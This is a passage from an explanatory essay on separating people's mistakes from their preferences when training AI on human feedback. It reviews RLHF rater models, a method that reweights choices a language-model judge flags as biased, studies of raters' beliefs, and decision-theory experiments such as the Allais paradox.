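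Labels are more reliable when an experimenter hands out the rewards. Filan mentioned a method from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning the prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. This avoids the problem that a second hundred dollars may be worth less to someone than the first. However, it assumes that people treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires, and the experiment may be meant to measure how far people depart from that theory.

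Once the rewards are fixed, bias is an empirical question. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then tried to fit the driving with a model that had no limit on attention. The model kept the true rewards but could include an extra reward for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount rate. Even the best fit drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes never reached the goal, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the original used about equally. This test ruled out a simple liking for ice, though an unrestricted reward function could presumably have fit better.

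The near-rational algorithm relies on its starting point to favour decompositions in which people mostly get what they want over their negated counterparts. Applied to Ruth's four nightly episodes, it would start with a planner that takes the larger reward and find rewards to match, ranking episodes above sleep. The fit would already be perfect, so nothing would push the planner towards the impulse model, and starting near rationality would amount to accepting the idle-talk model.

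It is unclear how strong this assumption is. Filan noted that the starting point's influence depends on how long the network is trained and on the size of the training steps, so researchers can use the method without specifying how close to optimal they assume people are. In the simulations, the near-rational algorithm did worst on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, getting about 76 percent of the reward, compared with almost 99 percent when using known rewards. As with the sign of β, testing how close to optimal real people are requires known rewards.

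Some models make the milder assumption that people act rationally given what they believe. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that infers how fast a user's memory fades and interprets odd actions as sensible choices by someone who has forgotten something. The claim about memory is easy to test. If a user in a maze keeps taking the wrong turn even with a map in front of her, forgetting is a poor explanation. She may have another bias, or she may not want to go where the researchers think she does.

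Both of Shah and colleagues' algorithms also assume that each agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same", because a single planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the researchers use one network for all tasks and rely on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. They call the assumption strong because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

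This is the easiest of the anchors to test. Researchers can fit a planner to someone's behaviour in one kind of task with known rewards and check whether it predicts her behaviour in another. The existing evidence isn't encouraging. Ghosal and colleagues' participants made reliable comparisons but clumsy demonstrations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in a data set with 97 raters, the rate of inconsistent answers varied more between themes than between people, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it well. People also change over time, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work on learning people's errors assumed fixed policies.

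### Centaur predicts choices without explaining them

None of these anchors is necessary if the aim is only to predict behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The training added only 0.15 percent to the model's parameters and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

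The researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment to test how well three kinds of model predicted their responses. The average error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for cognitive models designed for specific experiments, and 0.58 for the original Llama. This means the models typically assigned probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 percent, respectively, to the responses people gave. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Part of its advantage may come from adapting to individuals, because it reads each participant's earlier choices, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody.

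Centaur also did well on experiments unlike those in its training data. One used magic carpets in place of the spaceships in a familiar task. Another had three options, while the closest training experiments had two. Centaur's error in that experiment was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model.

Critics doubt that this tells us much about the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. But *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built from Centaur's simulated participants can generalise to real ones. AI agents developed the theories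 in fifty simulated experiments, and the researchers tested these theories on ten experiments with humans.

But even a version of Centaur that satisfied all its critics would not separate what people want from the errors they make. Its score depends only on the probabilities it gives to people's responses. Any two ways of splitting the same policy into wants and errors give the same probabilities, so even a perfect score would not settle which split to choose.

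One of Centaur's tests used logic problems based on the American law school admission test. Centaur scores well if it predicts the answers people choose, whether or not those answers are right. We know which answers are wrong because the problems come with an answer key, but there is no answer key for Ruth's evenings.

Prediction can still correct some claims about errors. If Centaur reliably predicts choices from the options on offer, those choices can't be random slips, even if a Boltzmann model treats them that way. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model had generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule mispredicted, in which people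 followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was much easier to understand.

It is still an open question whether following the better expert was a bias. Suppose only the best expert likes the first product, and only the two weakest like the second. One strategy in the original study adds up the ratings with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the second product wins by 1.3 to 0.9. But if those weights are the experts' chances of being right, and the experts judge independently, the best expert's rating gives odds of 9 to 1 for the first product, and the other two ratings together give odds of 3.5 to 1 against it. Combining these by Bayes' rule gives odds of about 2.6 to 1 for the first product. Choosing it is therefore a bias if the standard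 is the weighted sum, but correct if the standard is Bayes' rule. And if someone likes to own what the top expert recommends, choosing it serves her own aims whichever standard is used.

### Irrational raters or different tastes

Many recent RLHF methods estimate each rater's reliability together with the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a separate rationality parameter, and notes that many assume a rater is equally expert in all contexts. The data on inconsistent raters count against that assumption. The models differ more deeply in how they interpret disagreement.

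Suppose most raters pick a long answer over a short one 73 percent of the time, while a minority picks it 27 percent of the time. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all raters share one reward function and differ only in rationality, which can be negative. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead gives each user a reliability between 0, for tossing a coin, and 1. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) discusses an approach in which raters have different reward functions, each a weighted mixture of a few shared ones. If each model treats the majority as reliable, they describe the minority like this:

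| Model | What differs between raters | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Rationality, positive or negative | Prefers long answers but usually picks what it likes less |
| *Users as Annotators* | Reliability from 0 to 1 | Picks at random |
| *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* | Rewards | Prefers short answers |

The data count against the middle row, because people who pick at random would choose the long answer 50 percent of the time, not 27 percent. The other two rows fit the data perfectly, but an AI trained on the first would give everyone long answers, while one trained on the last could give the minority short ones.

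Liu and colleagues' model also needs an assumption to determine which group is irrational. They assume that part of the rationality function is known in advance and isn't zero, because rationality and reward would otherwise be indistinguishable. Suppose this known part is 1 for everyone, and the model learns an adjustment for the minority. The majority then has a rationality of 1, the minority has −1, and long answers are better by 1. If the model learns the adjustment for the majority instead, the minority has a rationality of 1, the majority has −1, and short answers are better by 1. Both versions predict exactly the same ratings, so the way the group variable is coded determines which group counts as irrational.

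A researcher could give both groups questions with known correct answers. If the minority did as well as the majority, it would be hard to argue that its members generally pick what they like less. They might still do that when judging length, but that would be a strange bias, and most people would rather conclude that they like short answers.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try not to treat disagreement as a fault in anyone. Their model gives each answer an average reward and a variance, so an answer that divides people can have the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre, but a higher variance. As with the Boltzmann rule, comparisons alone can't determine the zero point or scale of these numbers, so the researchers add two labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality. If 84 percent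 of similar answers clear a bar at 0 and half clear a bar at 1, the average and standard deviation must both be 1.

Fang and colleagues prove that two such bars are enough, and the method improved results on four data sets. Most preference data sets don't include labels of this kind, so the researchers took them from existing reward models and from language models acting as judges. If one of those models had learned to score length as if it were quality, its labels would pass on that error.

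## Deciding which answers count as mistakes when training AI on human feedback

More feedback can't correct a bias that most raters share. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and three colleagues therefore use a language model to judge which individual choices look biased, and they lower the rationality parameter β for those choices. This can only work if somebody has settled which choices are biased.

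### Lowering β one choice at a time

The leading example is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Raters who commit it will prefer a chatbot's wrong answer to its right one.

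The judge, a language model, sees the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. It estimates the probability D that bias influenced the choice, and a formula turns D into β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. On the larger of their two data sets, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4:

| Judge's estimate D | β |
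|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The formula works almost like an on-off switch. D describes the rater's choice rather than the question, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps a β near 1.

Suppose one of four raters picks the right answer, and the judge gives that choice a D of 0.3. The other three pick the wrong answer, and the judge gives their choices a D of 0.5. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward function scores the wrong answer higher by 1.1, which matches the 3-to-1 vote because exp(1.1) is about 3. With the β values in the table, it scores the right answer higher by about 2.5.

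Strictly speaking, the adjusted rule no longer describes how people choose. With a reward gap of 2.5, it gives a probability of 91 percent to picking the right answer and 47 percent to picking the wrong one. For a rater who has to pick one of the two, these should add up to 100 percent. They add up to 138 percent because β now depends on which answer she picked, whereas a planner has to fix her reliability before she picks. The adjusted β is a weight on evidence, and Horter and colleagues also describe it as one. Raters' choices can't refute a set of weights the way they can refute the Boltzmann rule.

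Horter and colleagues also tried a version in which β depended only on the question, which could have been a planner. On their smaller data set, the AI trained this way gave the right answer 9.4 percent of the time, no better than with β fixed at 1 (9.9 percent). The more popular answer gets the higher reward whenever β is positive and the same for both answers.

### Where the standard enters

The smaller data set has 205 multiple-choice questions by Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. The larger has about 29,000 test cases by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Both sets were written to test language models for human biases. Horter and colleagues cut each question down to two answers, one labelled biased and one unbiased, and simulated the raters. For each question, the simulated raters chose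 the biased answer three times and the unbiased answer once. The researchers then fitted reward models to these choices and used them to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. These are the shares of unbiased answers it gave to new questions:

| Training | Malberg and colleagues' cases | Zhong and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| β fixed | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
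| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or setting it at random, worked as badly as fixing it at 1. The gain over the untrained model is reliable for the larger set but could be chance for the smaller one, which had only 21 test questions. Random guessing between the two answers would have scored about 50 percent.

In the most revealing variant, the simulated raters chose each answer equally often, so their choices held no information about which answer was better. The trained model gave the unbiased answer 47.9 percent of the time when β was fixed at 1 and 82.7 percent of the time when the judge set β. All of that improvement must have come from the judge, which agreed with the labels on 82.2 percent of pairs. Horter and colleagues say they want to learn the preferences people would express without bias. But these simulated raters had no preferences beyond the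 labels, so the experiment shows that an AI can learn a judge's opinions from choices that don't support them.

The judge's scores, in turn, depended partly on the labels. For some biases, the small model that judged the larger data set tended to call the unbiased answer biased. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing the judge's scores where necessary. They also chose k and θ to separate the choices labelled biased from the rest. For the smaller set they used a much stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which agreed with the labels 98 percent of the time without correction. Reversing the scores is a small-scale version of the sign flip in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the raters' choices stay the same while the 20 labels for each bias determine which answer counts as the error.

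Finally, success is measured by agreement with the same labels. On each of the 21 biases where the judge agreed with the labels over 85 percent of the time, the method improved the trained model by more than 80 percentage points. On the four biases where the judge did little better than chance, the model improved by at most one point. This is good evidence that the method trains the model to apply the judge's standard, whatever that standard is, and it would be equally good evidence if someone had swapped all the labels.

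### Errors of fact, inconsistencies and tastes

Whether the labels are right depends on the bias. Of Zhong and colleagues' 205 questions, 140 are about probability and statistics, including the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails to be more likely after a run of heads). These questions have right answers that anyone can check. Labelling a choice a mistake still assumes that the rater wanted the chatbot to be correct, but hardly anyone would object to that. What raters understood is also an empirical question. Someone who takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist" has answered a different question, perhaps correctly. Rewording the options would help to show whether raters read them this way.

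Other biases are inconsistencies. In Malberg and colleagues' test for anchoring, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. In one version, she is first asked whether she intends to spend more than 87 percent. No particular budget is correct, but her answer is biased if mentioning the number changed it. These tests usually measure bias as the difference between the answers to the two versions, divided by the larger answer. Someone who rates a product 6 out of 7 when she hears that 90 percent of buyers were satisfied, and 3 when she hears that 10 percent were not, has a bias of 0.5. If the wording shouldn't matter, at least one of her ratings is wrong, but the measure doesn't show which.

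A third group of tests has no right answer, and a consistent person with unusual or even ordinary tastes could fail them:

| Bias | Behaviour that counts as biased | A reason someone might have for it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Takes a sure gain over a gamble that could lose money | Can't afford the loss |
| Endowment effect | Asks more for something she owns than she would pay for it | Has become attached to it |
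| In-group bias | Gives a reward to a member of her own group | Values loyalty |
| Reactance | Keeps up a habit more when ordered to stop than when advised to | Minds taking orders |
| Risk compensation | Takes a risk more often after a new rule makes it safer | The risk is smaller |
| Negativity bias | Gives more weight to three bad features than to three good ones | One of the bad features rules it out |

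The loss aversion test offers a sure gain, say $100, or an even chance of losing $100 or winning more than twice that amount. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but this is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. With a prize of $250, the gamble is worth $75 on average, so a person who cares only about average winnings should take the $100, yet the test would count that choice as loss aversion. With a prize of $400, the gamble is worth $150 on average, so refusing it gives up $50. Refusing is still not a mistake by the chooser's own aims if she would rather not risk $100.

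Risk compensation is an even odder thing to train out of an AI. If a new safety rule halves the danger of an activity, the benefits of doing more of it will often outweigh the danger. Malberg and colleagues note that the effect has been attributed to rational economic behaviour, yet a choice that ignores the new rule counts as unbiased.

To choose these biases, Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188, counted how many management publications mentioned each, and took the 30 most discussed that they could test. This is a sensible way to find out what managers worry about, but it doesn't show which biases are mistakes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which reuses the tests, lists loss aversion and the endowment effect as decision-making heuristics, separately from reasoning errors such as confirmation bias. Zhong and colleagues go further and argue that some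 biases are useful shortcuts that AI developers shouldn't try to eliminate.

One option is to use only tasks with correct answers that a computer can work out, like those in *CogBias* (2026), another benchmark for language models. But this would not help with most of what raters compare, such as whether an answer is too blunt or gives too many warnings.

### The worry about paternalism

Horter and colleagues ask what it means to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one she expressed, and they see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback. They respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that people rely on shortcuts because they are short of time, which is no reason to build the same shortcuts into an AI whose advice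 people may then accept without much thought.

The first part works for the Linda problem, where the experiments show that people get a factual question wrong. For loss aversion, the experiments show that people predictably weigh losses more heavily than gains. Calling this less rational adds a standard that the experiments didn't test. The formula also applies to every choice the judge reads, not just those in well-studied situations. Horter and colleagues dropped a term for how likely the situation was to cause bias because the method worked better without it. The broader scope made no difference in their experiments, since every question came from a test of bias. In ordinary feedback, the judge would also read choices between two poems or two apologies.

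The second part is stronger. An AI has time to work out the probabilities about Linda, so it doesn't need a human shortcut. But extra time doesn't tell it how much a loss of $100 should count. Suppose Ruth chooses four times between watching four episodes and having an early night, and she picks the episodes three times. If the judge considers choosing the episodes impulsive, the early night wins, just as the right answer to the Linda problem did. On the idle-talk model, she meant all three choices of the episodes, and picking them more often wouldn't help her, because each new choice would get the same low β.

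The reply therefore justifies correcting raters' errors of fact, and perhaps their inconsistencies if there is some way to tell which of two conflicting answers to keep. It would justify correcting their tastes only if the raters supported the correction, for example by reviewing their own choices and agreeing with the judge.

### What raters believe about the AI

Some choices look like mistakes only because we don't know what the rater believes. Suppose a rater prefers a video of a car driving slowly behind a lorry to one in which it overtakes safely. She may be timid, or she may doubt that the car could overtake safely again. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask a descriptive question and a normative one: whether raters' beliefs about an AI's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer, and which beliefs raters ought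 to have.

To answer the descriptive question, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious. After removing people who failed attention checks and making the groups equal in size, the researchers had 46 people in each group. They analysed only the answers people were extremely confident about.

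People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65 percent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. This is modest evidence that raters think about what the car will do next. The regret-based model, in which people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available, assumes that raters expect the car to drive perfectly from then on.

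To illustrate the normative question, Dandekar and colleagues compare a short road along a cliff with a longer one inland. Suppose arriving is worth 10 by the short road and 6 by the long one, and going over the cliff is worth −200. The short road is then better if the car goes over on fewer than about 2 percent of trips. If a rater prefers the short road because she expects perfect driving, her feedback may train a clumsy car to take it, which could kill the passengers. Her mistake is an ordinary false belief about how well the car drives, and crash statistics would correct it.

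But the limit of 2 percent also depends on the −200. If going over the cliff is worth −2,000, the limit is 0.2 percent, and we can't learn from crash statistics which figure is right. Dandekar and colleagues take a reward function as given and define the ideal beliefs as those that lead raters to train the AI with the highest reward. What raters should believe is then an empirical question, but someone must first choose the reward function, which means deciding how much danger is worth accepting to save time. This is also why the driving study can't show which group gave the better answers.

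Another awkward consequence of the definition is that raters should sometimes believe something false, because the beliefs that produce the best AI don't have to be true. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters and an agent on a grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often the raters thought it did. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four rates of random movement. But when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, raters who thought it never did trained it to an average reward of 3.11, against 1.47 for raters who knew the truth.

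Dandekar and colleagues don't recommend this. They advise developers to show raters typical samples of what the AI currently does, and they call it manipulation to hide the AI's failures to steer raters' answers. One reason they give is that misleading raters undermines the raters' autonomy. That is a good reason, but it is a value judgment about how to treat raters, and the highest-reward definition leaves it out.

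### Changing the raters to fit the model

Showing raters a video changes their answers by changing what they believe, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed answers by telling people what to look for. Their mildest method only reworded the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to get judgments based on summed reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to get judgments based on regret.

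Which outcome was better and which decision was better are different questions, and a sensible person can answer them differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of a lottery, where winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying a ticket was a poor decision either way. A rater who prefers the winner when asked about outcomes, and neither when asked about decisions, hasn't changed her mind or made an error. Researchers make a mistake if they then feed her answers about outcomes to an algorithm that assumes she was judging decisions.

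If researchers first train people to follow a model, a good fit between the model and their answers mostly shows that the training worked. The training can still be useful, because it helps researchers interpret the answers. People don't naturally express political opinions by marking one box with a cross, for example, but election officials tell them to do so, and vote counters therefore know what a cross means.

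The experiments also show that a model can fit people's choices better and still give a worse estimate of what they want. Ten people trained to judge by summed reward made choices that fitted that rule much better than those of ten untrained people. Yet the reward functions that an algorithm inferred from the trained group's choices led to good behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the trained raters following summed reward more closely, since that rule, as described earlier, carries less information about the goal.

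Rewording a question can also shift answers in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up and the points it had already collected. The answers moved significantly towards the regret rule instead. Small changes in wording clearly can matter, but the size of such effects is uncertain because each group had only nine or ten people.

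The experiments did not change people's reward functions, almost by definition, because the researchers taught everyone beforehand how many points each object was worth. With real raters, nobody could check whether their reward functions had stayed the same. A person who spends a month rating answers for good decision-making may come to care more about how decisions are made and less about their results.

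### Are there true values to recover?

Correcting raters' choices assumes that they have true preferences which their choices misrepresent. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether such "true" values exist. They leave the question open, and the answer probably varies from case to case. Most people who pick the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem presumably want to be right about probabilities, so correcting their answer reflects a preference they actually have. A rater who refuses a gamble at noon and accepts it after lunch may have no settled attitude to risk behind either choice.

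A rater may also have more than one preference that could count as the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew that their answers would train a machine sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. A rater might enjoy rude jokes and still mark them down. Someone looking for signs of bias could attribute the low marks to a wish to look respectable, although they may be the most considered answers the rater gives.

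Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether a correction could remove valuable information. In one of their examples, from research on allocating donated kidneys, people became indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. A reward model would treat their wavering as noise or as a sign that two patients have equal claims. But they may waver because they find the choice very hard, and an AI that helps allocate kidneys should probably take that into account.

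Developers can prevent some distortions without deciding what a rater really thinks. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who considers an answer worth 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, she pulls the average down from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own view. If the developers use the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 0 or 3, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But using the median protects only against deliberate exaggeration. If most raters have the same bias, the median will reflect it.

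Their last question is whether someone could abuse the power to correct feedback to get rid of inconvenient answers. The method of Horter and colleagues shows how easy this would be. Suppose a carmaker trains a chatbot to describe its cars, and three raters in four prefer a description that focuses on the faulty brakes to one that praises the seats. Giving more weight to bad features than to good ones is negativity bias, the last entry in the table above. If the judge flags their choices, the chatbot will learn to praise the seats. The company wouldn't have to delete or alter any rater's answer, and it could cite decades of research on the bias. To find out what had happened, the raters would need to see the β attached to each of their choices and the twenty labelled examples behind it.

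## Experiments that try to tell mistakes from preferences

Researchers can ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, instead of letting a judge decide. The statistician Leonard Savage judged his own choices this way. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers broke a principle of his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, he changed his mind and wrote that he had corrected an error.

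In Savage's version of the problem, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. These are the prizes in millions of francs:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, but D over C. Savage objected that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to choose either way. If we cover up the last column, the two choices are identical. His sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who picks A to pick C as well.

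Allais thought a sensible person could pick A and D. A guarantees a fortune, and a prudent person may care a lot about the guarantee. With C or D she will probably win nothing, so she may reasonably prefer D, which offers a slightly smaller chance of a prize five times as large.

### Hearing the arguments

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices like these. Those who had broken the principle then read Savage's argument against breaking it, those who had followed it read Allais's argument against following it, and everyone chose again. If people broke the principle only because they hadn't thought about it, few should have broken it the second time, but 17 of the 29 did.

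Slovic and Tversky also had new participants rate both arguments before choosing. These participants tended to rate Allais's argument higher and then choose as Savage recommended. Both the ratings and the choices came after reflection, so it is unclear which shows what the participants really thought.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the original test with 147 people, real money and much smaller prizes:

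| First choices | Argument they read | Switched afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle (60 people) | Savage's | 32 |
| Followed the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 33 |

Each argument persuaded many people, but the number who broke the principle hardly changed, from 60 to 61. At first, they were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse one (B and C), which has no well-known defence. By the end, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the reverse. Sixteen people had switched from the reverse pattern to following the principle, and two had switched the other way. This is some evidence that the reverse pattern is usually a slip and that Allais's pattern is, for some people, a considered preference. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had also given some people an argument for the reverse pattern.

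These results rule out both the hypothesis that everyone who breaks the principle is making a mistake by their own standards and the hypothesis that they all mean to break it. Many people broke it again after reading why they shouldn't, but about half of those who had broken it changed their choices. The experiments don't show who was right when one person moved from Allais to Savage and another moved the other way.

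### Breaking a rule one has endorsed

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted to follow, and only then showed them gambles. The researchers count breaking a rule as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by the violation after understanding the rule and what it implies for her choices. A mistake in this sense is a choice that fails the chooser's own aims.

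Nielsen and Rehbeck tested six rules from decision theory on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. If people endorsed a rule, it determined one of their later choices, with real money at stake. Otherwise, they made that choice themselves. To check whether people would endorse any rule they were shown, the experiment also included six opposite rules as controls, such as choosing C over A in the example above. On average, about 85 percent of people endorsed each real rule and about 10 percent endorsed each control rule.

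Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to get them to break the rules. Endorsing a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, a screen showed each person every conflict between a rule she had endorsed and her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. These are the percentages of conflicts that people resolved in each way (the rows don't add up to 100 because a few people did both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule):

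| Rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence: ignore a change to a part that both lotteries share | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence: if you pick A over B, pick a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C | 34 | 16 | 47 |
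| Dominance: pick the lottery with better chances of a large prize, whatever counts as large | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six rules | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All control rules | 20 | 35 | 33 |

If people had broken the rules because they disagreed with them, they should have dropped the rules once they saw the conflict. They more often did so with the control rules. With the real rules, they were over three times as likely to change their choices. This is good evidence that many of these choices were mistakes by the choosers' own standards, at least for the first three rules in the table.

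The results for the bottom rules are harder to interpret. Dominance was the most popular rule, endorsed by 90 percent, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to break it. Yet people left half of their conflicts with it unresolved. They may not have understood the explanation, or may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last. So someone who keeps breaking a rule doesn't necessarily reject it. For the same reason, the 47 percent of unresolved conflicts over independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle, give Allais little support.

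### Why the revised choice should count

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices are a better guide to what people want, because people have strictly more information when they revise. This is a more careful version of the assumption that expressed regret is accurate. It is plausible in their experiment, where people reconsider a small gamble in the same room within the hour.

It works less well for Ruth. At midnight she knows more than she did at noon, including how the third episode ended. If better-informed choices always overruled earlier ones, her decision to keep watching would overrule her plan to go to bed. Nielsen and Rehbeck could reply that she needs to see the rule and the choice side by side. An app could show "bed by eleven" next to the play button at 11:45. But she might drop the rule then and keep it if she saw the same screen at breakfast, so someone would have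 to decide which answer counts.

People may also change their choices just to look consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral language and making it as easy to drop the rule as to change the choices. When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule, they sided with the rule 79 percent of the time if it was a real rule and 36 percent of the time if it was a control rule. A wish to look consistent wouldn't explain that difference.

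The check worked less well online, where 500 people considered only independence and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent too. Even in the laboratory, the difference between these two rules could have been due to chance. People who scored below average on a test of reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Online participants tend to pay less attention, and independence is probably the most complicated of the six rules. Still, some participants may have been following whatever rule was on the screen.

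Unlike many of Slovic and Tversky's participants, nobody in this experiment read an argument for breaking a rule. An experimenter could easily add Allais's argument to the screen that shows the conflict. If far fewer people then changed their choices to fit independence, the proportion of choices that count as mistakes would depend partly on which arguments the experimenter chose to show.

### Taking the risk out of a lottery

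Another way to test whether a pattern of choices expresses a preference is to remove what the preference is supposedly about. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) tests attitudes to risk this way.

People tend to value a 10 percent chance of $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at less than its average payoff of $22.50. They will also pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90 percent chance. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, explains this by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. It also assumes loss aversion.

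Oprea described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. For a 90 percent chance of $25, 90 of the boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, and the participant gets the contents of one box picked at random. He then offered what he calls a mirror of the lottery, which has the same boxes but pays the average of all 100. This mirror always pays $22.50, so someone who would rather have $19 gives up $3.50.

This gives the experimenter a correct answer that hardly anyone would dispute, which is usually missing. It requires only the assumption that participants prefer more money to less. If the pattern in people's valuations comes only from their attitudes to risk, they should value every mirror correctly. If it comes from the difficulty of working out what a set of boxes is worth, they should make the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries.

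The 184 people in the main experiment did make similar errors. On average, the pattern for large and small probabilities was 97 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors tended to show a stronger pattern with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). A theory based purely on attitudes to risk would predict the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14 percent of participants fit that prediction.

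Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea thinks people use rough shortcuts to avoid the effort of setting up the problem. When the participants were students and the stakes were five times as high, the pattern was weaker and the mirrors reproduced less of it (82 percent for large and small probabilities, and 54 percent for loss aversion). Oprea concludes that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as something people want.

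### Were the participants confused?

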